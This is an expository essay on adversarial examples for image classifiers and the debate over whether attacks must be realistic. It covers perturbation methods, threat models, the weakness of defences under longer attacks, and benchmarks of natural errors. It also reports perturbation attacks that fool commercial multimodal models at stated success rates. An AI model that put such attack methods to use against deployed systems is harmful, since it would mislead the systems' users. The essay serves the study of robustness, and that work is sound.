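# Do adversarial examples have to be realistic to tell us anything?

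## What adversarial examples are, and what "realistic" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The term dates from 2013 and comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with pictures that a neural network classified correctly and used optimisation to find a slight change to the pixel values, called a perturbation, that would alter the network's answer. The altered picture typically looked the same as the original to a person. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

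Random noise lowers a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues brought accuracy on images of handwritten digits down to 0% with tiny perturbations built for the classifier. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, brought it down only to 51%.

These patterns almost never appear in ordinary data, and researchers disagree about whether it matters that models fail on them. Some think only attacks that a real adversary would carry out matter for security. Others want to test models on naturally occurring inputs. A third group values unnatural inputs as evidence of what a model has learned.

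Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Many papers, including *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), define an adversarial example narrowly, as a small perturbation added to an input that causes a misclassification. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) preferred the wide definition given at the start, which requires only that an adversary supplied the input. Under that definition, a spam email written from scratch counts just as a doctored photograph does. The meaning of "realistic" is even less fixed.

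### The standard attack

Most research on small perturbations treats the attack as an optimisation problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put into the form now in common use. With a limit on size as the rule for which changes count, it reads:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers (for a colour image, three per pixel), and y is its correct label. θ is the model's parameters, which training has set and the attacker doesn't change. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker tries to increase this loss, which training was meant to reduce. The perturbation δ has one number for each entry of x. Its size is ‖δ‖ₚ, the Lp norm, and the budget ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed.

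The choice of p determines how the size of a change is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the so-called L0 norm counts how many entries have changed. RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers under attack. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), the task researchers most often report on it uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, which means each value can change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes.

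*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to find an approximate solution with little computation. Its fast gradient sign method works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves every value by ε in that direction. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger version, projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one. Both are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can read the model's internals. A black-box attacker cannot, and must either query the model repeatedly or build the attack on another model and hope that it also works on the target, which is known as transfer.

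Defenders use the same formula too. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack. In adversarial training, the developer runs the attack during training and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the inputs the attack produces. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

The formula keeps y fixed, which assumes that the original answer is still right after the change. A small budget is meant to ensure this, but doesn't always. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, recalled that the 2014 paper used Lp norms as a toy problem because evaluation would be easy, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder settings. The norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet for most images it counts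 as a large perturbation under any Lp norm.

Larger and newer models are still vulnerable. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests an attack meant to make a model describe one picture as though it were another. Against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, its average success rate was 4.0% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255, which is well above what researchers usually treat as imperceptible. "Small" therefore covers a range in which the same attack goes from nearly useless to mostly successful. A later attack of the same type, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial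 Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), averaged 66.7% success across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Why a tiny change can have a large effect

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which a test set would rarely include. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, in which many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the model's output.

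A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. It might label an image "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314.

The attacker raises each value whose weight is positive by 0.0314 and lowers each value whose weight is negative by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.000314, to the score, so all 3,072 changes together raise it by about 0.96. An image that scored −0.5, fairly clearly a dog, now scores about +0.46.

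If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down, the changes are exactly as large as before under any Lp norm, but about half raise the score and half lower it. The expected total change in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is 0.000314 × √3,072, or about 0.017. To change the model's answer from dog to cat, the total would have to be almost 29 standard deviations from its average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of this kind, the chance of that is below one in 10¹⁷⁹. We have no reason to expect sensor noise to follow the signs of a model's weights, so ordinary noise almost never contains an adversarial pattern.

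The gap widens as inputs grow. With n values, weights of average size m and a budget of ε, the aligned perturbation moves the score by ε × m × n, while the random one's effect typically grows only with the square root of n. If the weights are equal in size, the ratio is about 55 for 3,072 values and about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues found the effect in trained models too. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after an aligned perturbation with a budget of 0.25, though the perturbation looked unrelated to 3s or 7s to a person. They also tried to protect a neural network by training it on noisy images. Without protection, the network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training with random changes of plus or minus ε to each pixel reduced this only to 86.2%, while adversarial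 training reduced it to 17.9%. The random noise was as large as the attack but rarely pointed in a harmful direction, so the network learned little from it.

Neural networks are not linear, so the linear explanation applies only if they behave roughly linearly around a given input. The evidence that they do is decent but incomplete. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the harmful direction, the wrong answers filled a continuous stretch, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets. They also tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples built for a deep network. When both models erred, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, as expected if they had learned similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity does not explain every mistake. Under either explanation, a test set drawn from ordinary data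 will almost never expose the weakness.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

A researcher who calls an adversarial example unrealistic may mean that it isn't natural, where a natural input is one found in ordinary data without anyone trying to fool the model. The optimised pixel patterns described above are not natural in this sense. Models also misclassify some real images that have no artificial perturbation, and *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) follows common usage in calling these "natural adversarial examples". The name is loose, because nobody made these images to fool a model.

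An adversarial example can also be called unrealistic because nobody could carry out the attack. A feasible input is one that somebody could produce and deliver to the system, whether or not it would ever occur by itself. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses "realistic" in roughly this way, for attacks that are reasonably possible given what the attacker knows and can change in the surroundings. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security* applies the word to knowledge alone, and calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because their owners keep the parameters secret. Pixel perturbations can be feasible even when the parameters are secret. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images perturbed with the help of publicly available models also work on commercial ones,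 and that a screenshot of such an image is enough to mislead a reverse image search.

An attack can be possible even if nobody would have a reason to attempt it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines a published attack on a healthcare detection model and concludes that carrying it out would require help from technical staff. But an insider with that much access could bypass the model instead. In the fullest sense, a realistic attack is one that an adversary with plausible goals, knowledge and means could carry out and would have reason to choose over the alternatives.

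An input can easily be realistic in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a spammer might misspell the words that a spam filter looks for. Nobody would write like that if there were no filter, so the email is not a natural input. But it is feasible and takes almost no effort, and Gilmer and colleagues describe the tactic as common among real spammers. A security team would make it a high priority, even though a test set of ordinary correspondence would exclude it as unnatural.

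### What a failure can be evidence of

Which meaning of "realistic" matters depends on what we want to learn. For security, we want to know whether someone could use the failure to do harm. That requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with models that predict how their surroundings will change, treats an attack claim as meaningless without a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. A trigger that an attacker hides in the training data and a printed patch that makes a robot clumsier pose different risks, so a 60% success rate for both would not make them equally serious.

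How often a model goes wrong when nobody is interfering is a separate question, and the answer depends on how common each kind of input is. *Towards Safe World Models* classes rare and unfamiliar conditions as non-adversarial when they arise from the environment, and asks for a description of the operating conditions "without inventing an attacker". If an attack succeeds on 60% of photographs, we still can't work out how many unaltered photographs the same model misdescribes.

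Frequency matters much less to someone who wants to know what the model has learned. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers that do well on their test sets to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occuring data" but is a façade elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues likewise thought that small perturbations, apart from their security implications, showed that models were not learning the underlying concepts robustly. An input that no attacker would send could still support that conclusion, provided it has a right answer and the model gets it wrong.

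The standard formula describes the worst case, meaning the most damaging perturbation within the budget, whether or not anyone would look for it. If the loss stays low for every allowed δ, no allowed attack can succeed, and Mądry and colleagues valued the formula for offering this kind of guarantee. One successful attack proves that a failure exists within the budget, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that there is none, because the search may have been weak. Computing the true worst case is intractable in general, and Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be less robust than first reported.

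### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues described attacks as a game between an attacker and a defender, and asked researchers to state its rules. The rules specify whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any error (an untargeted one). They also specify how much the attacker knows, from full access to the model down to a handful of queries, and who moves first. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. The standard formula usually assumes instead that the model is finished and the attacker adapts to it.

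They gave most attention to the action space, meaning the set of inputs that the attacker may submit, and distinguished five.

| Action space | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given input, so slightly that a person cannot tell it from the original | Faint pixel changes to a photograph that flip a classifier's answer |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to evade a copyright detector |
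| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that would look genuine to a person | Someone on a banned list disguises their face to pass recognition cameras while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a required payload | A malware author rewrites a program to evade a detector, but it must still do its damage |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | A thief holds whatever works in front of a stolen phone that unlocks by face |

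The pirate has to work from a particular match, and viewers will accept visible changes as long as they can follow the fight. The malware author doesn't have to start from an existing program, so there may be no perturbation for a norm to measure. The constraint is that the program has to run. Spammers who compose images from scratch to get past a filter also have no original to stay close to.

Of the five, the indistinguishable perturbation is closest to the standard formula. It is also the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real system where an attacker would need it. Much of their case against the research on small perturbations depends on the lack of such an example.

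## The case that only realistic attacks matter for security

Gilmer and colleagues criticised papers that present a defence against small perturbations as a gain in security. They exempted research with other motives, such as making models generalise better or imitate biological vision. They also exempted older work on spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion, some of which had started from real attackers. They argued that anyone who says a defence makes a system more secure should be able to describe an attacker it would stop.

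Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty defence papers, and nearly all used the rules of the standard formula, starting from a random example in the data. The papers occasionally mentioned real applications but almost never discussed them at length. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied project that had used these rules to protect a real system. They took the applications that the papers did mention and asked whether the rules fitted the situation, and whether an attacker would choose a small perturbation when other methods, some involving no machine learning, were available.

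### Easier ways to the same end

The most common example was a stop sign altered so slightly that people don't notice, but a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash doesn't need the change to be subtle. Covering the sign with a bag, pasting a picture of another sign over it, or knocking it down all take less skill. Knocking it down also works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle perturbation may fail when either changes, or may not transfer to the model in the car.

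Self-driving cars have to cope with missing or misleading signs even when nobody is attacking them. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary stop signs less accurately.

Another proposal was a licence plate that traffic cameras misread. The driver has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, because the police may stop the car for something else. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it in court. A perturbation that only a machine misreads is no help once a person checks the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs also stops people from reading it, as would a retractable cover or fake mud.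 Altering a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount has a similar flaw. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse it, so ordinary forgery may work better.

The rules themselves don't fit malware. In two of the defence papers, the attacker starts from a malicious program in the data and changes only a few of the features that the detector reads. Real malware authors are not confined to small changes, and sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. A detector that they can evade may still be worth running, for example if the features it reads are hard to change.

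Gilmer and colleagues accepted that an attacker often gains something from a less noticeable change, such as deniability or more time before anyone reacts. But none of the cases they considered required the change to be undetectable, because if no invisible perturbation works, the attacker can try a visible one or start from a different image.

This part of the argument rests on judgements about cost and convenience, which Gilmer and colleagues reached by reasoning rather than measurement. They called their scenarios sketches and acknowledged that someone might still find a realistic case for small perturbations. But a defence paper needed to describe only one plausible attacker to meet their standard, and most of the papers contained no attempt to do so.

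Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, accepted the argument about cost and pointed out that in most deployments nobody looks at the inputs, so there is no human observer to deceive. A machine that misses a small change may miss a large one too, so the attacker gains little by keeping it small. Serban and colleagues thought that small perturbations still mattered for robustness to things like sensor wear, which involve no attacker.

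In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argued that we can't rely on people to notice and report visible changes, because we can't have a person watch every input, least of all in systems that run at scale. A service that verifies millions of faces would lose its purpose if a human had to check each one. Where people do monitor inputs, an attacker can wait until they are away.

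Borji therefore dropped the limit on size from the definition. In his version, an altered input is an adversarial example if the right answer has stayed the same and the model gets it wrong, however obvious the alteration. This covers rotation, blur and changes of scale. Like Gilmer and colleagues, Borji objected to the limit, but he did not share their demand for a specific attacker. He reached the broader conclusion that models should withstand all of these changes whether or not an attacker would use them, and he suspected that this would take new kinds of model.

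A counterexample would have to be an attack that works only if people don't notice the change. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes a possible one, in which the attacker spreads harmless images that a safety filter will wrongly block. The images have to look untouched so that people keep sharing them.

### The test-set attack

The rules in the defence papers also allow an attack with no perturbation. The attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called this the test-set attack, because the usual test set already measures how well it will work. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, since each made some mistakes on unaltered test data.

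If a model errs on a share e of ordinary inputs, an attacker who picks inputs at random needs 1/e tries on average to find an error. The chance of finding at least one in k tries is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. A defence that raises e therefore makes this attack easier, and Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers whose defences raised e.

Adversarial training can make a network much easier to fool with unaltered images. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained several networks on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network classified 83.0% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 65.7% for one with full adversarial training. An attacker submitting random test images would get a first error after about 5.9 tries on the ordinary network and 2.9 on the defended one. The chance of success within five tries would be 61% against the ordinary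 network and 88% against the defended one. Adversarial training did raise robust accuracy from 0.0% to 6.7% under the strongest attack they ran, which had a budget of 16/255.

People already fool image classifiers for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for posts about Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They presumably had no special expertise and no access to the model. Some of the pictures were staged, but others were plain photographs of ordinary things.

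Lowering the error rate doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Gilmer and other colleagues had earlier shown, on an artificial, high-dimensional dataset, that a strong attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million test inputs. They had also proved that even a small error rate on that dataset means some inputs lie close to a mistake, so a defence could increase L2 robustness only by greatly reducing ordinary error. Nobody had shown that this limit holds for real images.

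The test-set attack also has limits, since it suits only an attacker who is satisfied with any error, can choose what to submit and faces no penalty for failed attempts. A pirate who wants to stream tonight's boxing match, for example, can't substitute a different match that the detector happens to miss.

### Two attacks on handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues ran a small experiment on the case where an attacker must keep certain content. They imagined someone trying to post humiliating pictures of a particular person on a social network that screens uploads automatically. The person has to remain recognisable, but the pictures can otherwise look as odd as the attacker likes.

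They used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, as a stand-in and required that the original digit stay clear. They targeted the defence that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other researchers had tried many times to break it within that limit and failed.

Their first attack changed only the background around the digit. They counted a pixel as part of the digit if its value was above 0.7 or it lay within two steps, across or down, of such a pixel. The attack could set every other pixel to any value, and it reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

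The second attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and tried new lines until one worked. It used no knowledge of the model's parameters, design or training data, and needed a median of six queries.

Gilmer and colleagues did not find the 0% surprising, because Mądry and colleagues had not designed their network for changes this large and the rule for finding the background was tailored to MNIST. The more useful finding is that a larger budget would not fix the problem. The altered images are so far from the originals, under any Lp norm, that a budget large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, so the defender would be training the model to give the same answer for a 3 and an 8.

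The experiment is as much a toy as the research it was used to criticise, because real attackers don't try to get handwritten digits past a filter. But it does show that a model can have high robust accuracy under one set of permitted changes and none under another. An attack's success also depends heavily on the rest of the system. Gilmer and colleagues noted that a social network might ban an attacker at the first prohibited upload, in which case an attack that typically needs six tries would usually fail.

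### Goodfellow's dissent

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped start the research on small perturbations and disagreed with part of the argument. Gilmer and colleagues printed his view in a separate subsection and two footnotes.

The others had written that a classifier that errs on a larger volume of the permitted inputs should intuitively be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume is usually irrelevant. For a given image and budget, the fast gradient sign method computes one altered image. All the images it could produce have zero volume in the space of possible inputs, yet nearly every one of them fools an undefended model. An attacker can easily exploit these errors because they are predictable.

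He thought security depended more on whether errors are easy to find, whether they can be repeated, and whether different models share them, which lets attacks transfer. By these standards, an error found by a test-set attack may be less useful to an attacker than it seems. An attacker who finds that an app mistakes one photograph of a granola bar for a hot dog has learned little about how it will classify the next photograph, whereas the gradient method works on almost any picture the attacker starts with.

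Each side is right about a different kind of attacker. The ordinary error rate is a good guide to the danger from someone who can use any error. It is much less useful when the attacker needs one particular image misread, and a reliable method for causing errors would help that attacker a great deal. Neither argument answers the earlier objection that the attacker may have no reason to keep the change small.

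Goodfellow also thought that research on small perturbations could be useful basic science if it revealed techniques for deep networks or shortcomings in them, and that it might later bear on security. His co-authors took a similar view and suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning, because mistakes found by optimisation are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible". But they rejected the claim that removing them had already made a real system safer.

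### How often an attacker must be present

If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and raises it on attacked ones, whether to use it depends on what share of inputs come from attackers. Goodfellow considered it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. He pointed to a comparison he had published with two colleagues, which shows how large that share must be before the defended model is the better choice.

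Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. The undefended model has accuracy C₀ on ordinary inputs and R₀ on attacked ones, and the defended model has C₁ and R₁. Switching to the defended model loses (1 − p)(C₀ − C₁) on ordinary inputs and gains p(R₁ − R₀) on attacked ones. The gain is larger when:

p > (C₀ − C₁) / [(C₀ − C₁) + (R₁ − R₀)]

The defence in the comparison came from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). It adds a penalty to adversarial training when the network's logits, its raw scores for the possible labels, differ between an image and its attacked version. For a picture of a cat, the penalty is meant to teach the network that both versions show the same cat, not only that each shows a cat.

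Kannan and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an attack budget of 16/255. The defended network got 72% of ordinary images and 27.9% of attacked images right, while an undefended network got 0.7% of attacked images right. The published break-even point was 7.1%, so the defended network would get more images right overall if attackers sent more than about one input in fourteen. That figure implies that the undefended network scored about 74.1% on ordinary images. The defence would then lose 2.1 percentage points on ordinary images and gain 27.2 on attacked ones, and 2.1 / (2.1 + 27.2) is roughly 7%.

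Kannan and colleagues had let their attack take at most 10 steps, and their result did not hold up against a longer one. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the same kind of attack on a released model for up to 1,000 steps, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%. Training had sometimes made the loss bumpier around each image, which made errors take longer to find but did not remove them.

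If 0.6% replaces 27.9%, the defended model is less accurate than the undefended one on both kinds of input, so no value of p would justify using it. That comparison is slightly unfair because the undefended model's 0.7% came from the weaker attack. If a longer attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, and the released model were as accurate on ordinary images as the published one, the break-even point would be about 78%.

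Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding about the released model but told Engstrom and colleagues that the numbers in the logit pairing paper came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach and colleagues then tested a different released model, tuned for a smaller version of ImageNet called Tiny ImageNet. A longer attack with 100 random starting points cut its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. They found that logit pairing seemed to help in some other settings, though by much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. On Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.2. Attackers would have to send about 95% of all inputs for the gain to offset the loss.

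The same calculation applies to adversarial training without logit pairing. Mosbach and colleagues measured the accuracies below under their strongest attacks, with a budget of 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for the others.

| Images | Ordinary accuracy, undefended and defended | Robust accuracy, undefended and defended | Break-even share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2%, 98.9% | 0.0%, 88.0% | 0.3% |
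| CIFAR-10 | 83.0%, 65.7% | 0.0%, 6.7% | 72% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.0%, 41.2% | 0.4%, 16.3% | 43% |

Adversarial training is worth having on handwritten digits even if attackers are rare, but on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10 it is worth having only if attackers outnumber everyone else. The estimated break-even share of attackers also depends on how strong an attack the evaluator used. With a 10-step attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network appeared to keep 16.0% accuracy, which would have put the break-even point at 52%.

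The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If an error caused by an attacker did ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the original 7.1% would fall to about 0.8%. The formula also treats p as fixed, although a defence may change how often people attack and what they try.

A more serious difficulty is that p includes only attackers who use the attack in the test, so it excludes people who knock over stop signs. If Gilmer and colleagues are right that real attackers have little reason to stay within an Lp budget, p may be close to zero even for a system under constant attack. Kannan and colleagues expected realistic attackers to use methods that Lp norms describe poorly, and did not consider their defence sufficient to secure a real system.

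### The argument since 2025

Gilmer and colleagues asked that security papers start from at least one real system and justify any rise in error on ordinary inputs. They suggested testing models on kinds of harmless alteration that the developers left out of training. They also noted that the best remedy may lie outside the model. For example, a voice assistant could alert its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone that unlocks by face could check depth as well as appearance.

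Part of the criticism is now a standard caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, describes the Lp budget as a threat model rather than a complete theory of what looks similar. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress on RobustBench has levelled off, and objects to budgets that treat every image and every direction of change alike.

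Researchers still study changes that are meant to be invisible. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) recommends judging attacks by both success rate and imperceptibility, across a range of budgets. Its experiments are purely digital, and it leaves physical attacks to future work because they differ substantially. Other attacks have no Lp limit but are still meant to produce images that look unaltered. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 human ratings of such images and found early signs that the attacks with high success rates were not the ones people found hard to notice.

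Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extended the criticism to certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size will change the model's answer to a given input. In some cases the guarantee holds only with high probability. A longer search for attacks overturned the claims for logit pairing, but it can't overturn a guarantee of this kind. Cullen and colleagues still warned that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security.

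Cullen and colleagues' main reason is that a certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered the input, the model may issue a certificate for the wrong answer. A useless model that gives the same answer to everything can certify every input. Certificates based on Lp norms are also unlikely to cover rotations or shifts, and an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. Cullen and colleagues wanted research on certification to begin from particular applications, much as Gilmer and colleagues had asked of defence papers. But they still took small perturbations seriously. They called adversarial examples a present danger, and they treated the size of a perturbation as a reliable guide to how detectable an attack is and how much effort it takes, a view Gilmer and colleagues had disputed.

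By contrast, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, thought that research on language models had lost something by giving up Lp limits, which they described as tractable but incomplete. An attacker who may do anything can usually get past any defence, so a test without constraints often can't show which defence is better. They proposed breaking the problem into narrower parts that researchers can measure and reproduce, and accepted that not every study has to address the whole problem.

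This is a reason to study simplified attacks, but a good score still isn't evidence of security. The earlier research had clear rules, yet Schwinn and colleagues recalled that later evaluations had shown most of the proposed defences to be flawed, often with attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Adversarial logit pairing, for example, was broken by the same attack Kannan and colleagues had used themselves, run for longer.

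## The case for testing on naturally occurring inputs

Most people who use an image classifier are not trying to fool it, but it still makes mistakes. A second group of researchers cares mainly about these accidental errors and wants to judge models on the inputs they will receive in practice. Justin Gilmer, who led the critique of defence papers, also belongs to this group. In slides for a talk, he gave the example of a medical imaging model that is trained on high-quality pictures taken in controlled settings and then has to work on pictures from phone cameras. This kind of difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

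Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, defined robustness as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions". This definition covers attacks as well as fog, poor lighting and objects in unusual places. It matters how often each condition arises. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, contrasted the worst case, which an attacker looks for, with the average case. The average case is a model's expected accuracy when each kind of damage to an image occurs about as often as it does in the world.

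### Graded corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to estimate average-case robustness. They took the validation images from ImageNet and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including several types of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity. Software adds the corruption without reference to any model, so the images aren't designed to fool a classifier, but they only imitate natural inputs.

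The main score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each kind of corruption, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, then average the 15 results. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on unaltered images, so it measures how much worse the network gets when the images are corrupted. These were some of the results in 2019:

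| Network | Error on unaltered images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because it made fewer on unaltered images to begin with. Corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on unaltered images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so anyone who relied on an ordinary test set to choose between them for use in bad weather would have picked the worse model.

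The benchmark is a rough stand-in for the average case. All 15 corruptions count equally, although they don't occur equally often in any real camera's images, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes the set for lacking rotations, shifts and partly hidden objects. Small details of how the images are stored also affect the results a great deal. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network on the most severe Gaussian noise and got 57% accuracy when they added the noise themselves. The same network got 10% on the published files, which had also gone through JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

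Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When an image gradually changed size, a network called ResNet-18 switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Adversarial logit pairing, the defence that a longer attack had broken, reduced the rate of switching by 41% on the Tiny ImageNet version of these sequences. Testing only against attacks would not have revealed this benefit.

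### Photographs that models get wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted a hard test of unaltered photographs. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a person would rarely confuse, so that errors would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded photographs of these classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photo.

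They threw a photograph away if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then cut the list so that no single confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, appeared more than 15 times. Finally, they checked the rest by hand and kept only clear pictures that belonged to a single class. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, got 2.17% of the ImageNet-A pictures right. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students got about 90% on ImageNet-A. The best network in the 2021 revision of the paper was DeiT-base, which has a different design from ResNet-50 and scored 28.2%. These networks are all at least five years old, so their scores don't show how well current networks do.

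Many of the errors suggested that the networks relied on colour, texture or background. They tended to label images containing a hummingbird feeder as hummingbirds, and images containing snow as shovels. One classifier labelled different frames of a video of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%, while pre-training on about ten times as much data raised it to 11.41%.

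Hendrycks and colleagues in effect carried out the test-set attack on a large scale when they built ImageNet-A, by collecting ordinary photographs and keeping the ones that fooled a classifier. Goodfellow had doubted that errors found this way would be much use to an attacker, partly because security depends on whether different models share them. The ImageNet-A photographs also fooled networks that played no part in the selection, so models do share many of these errors.

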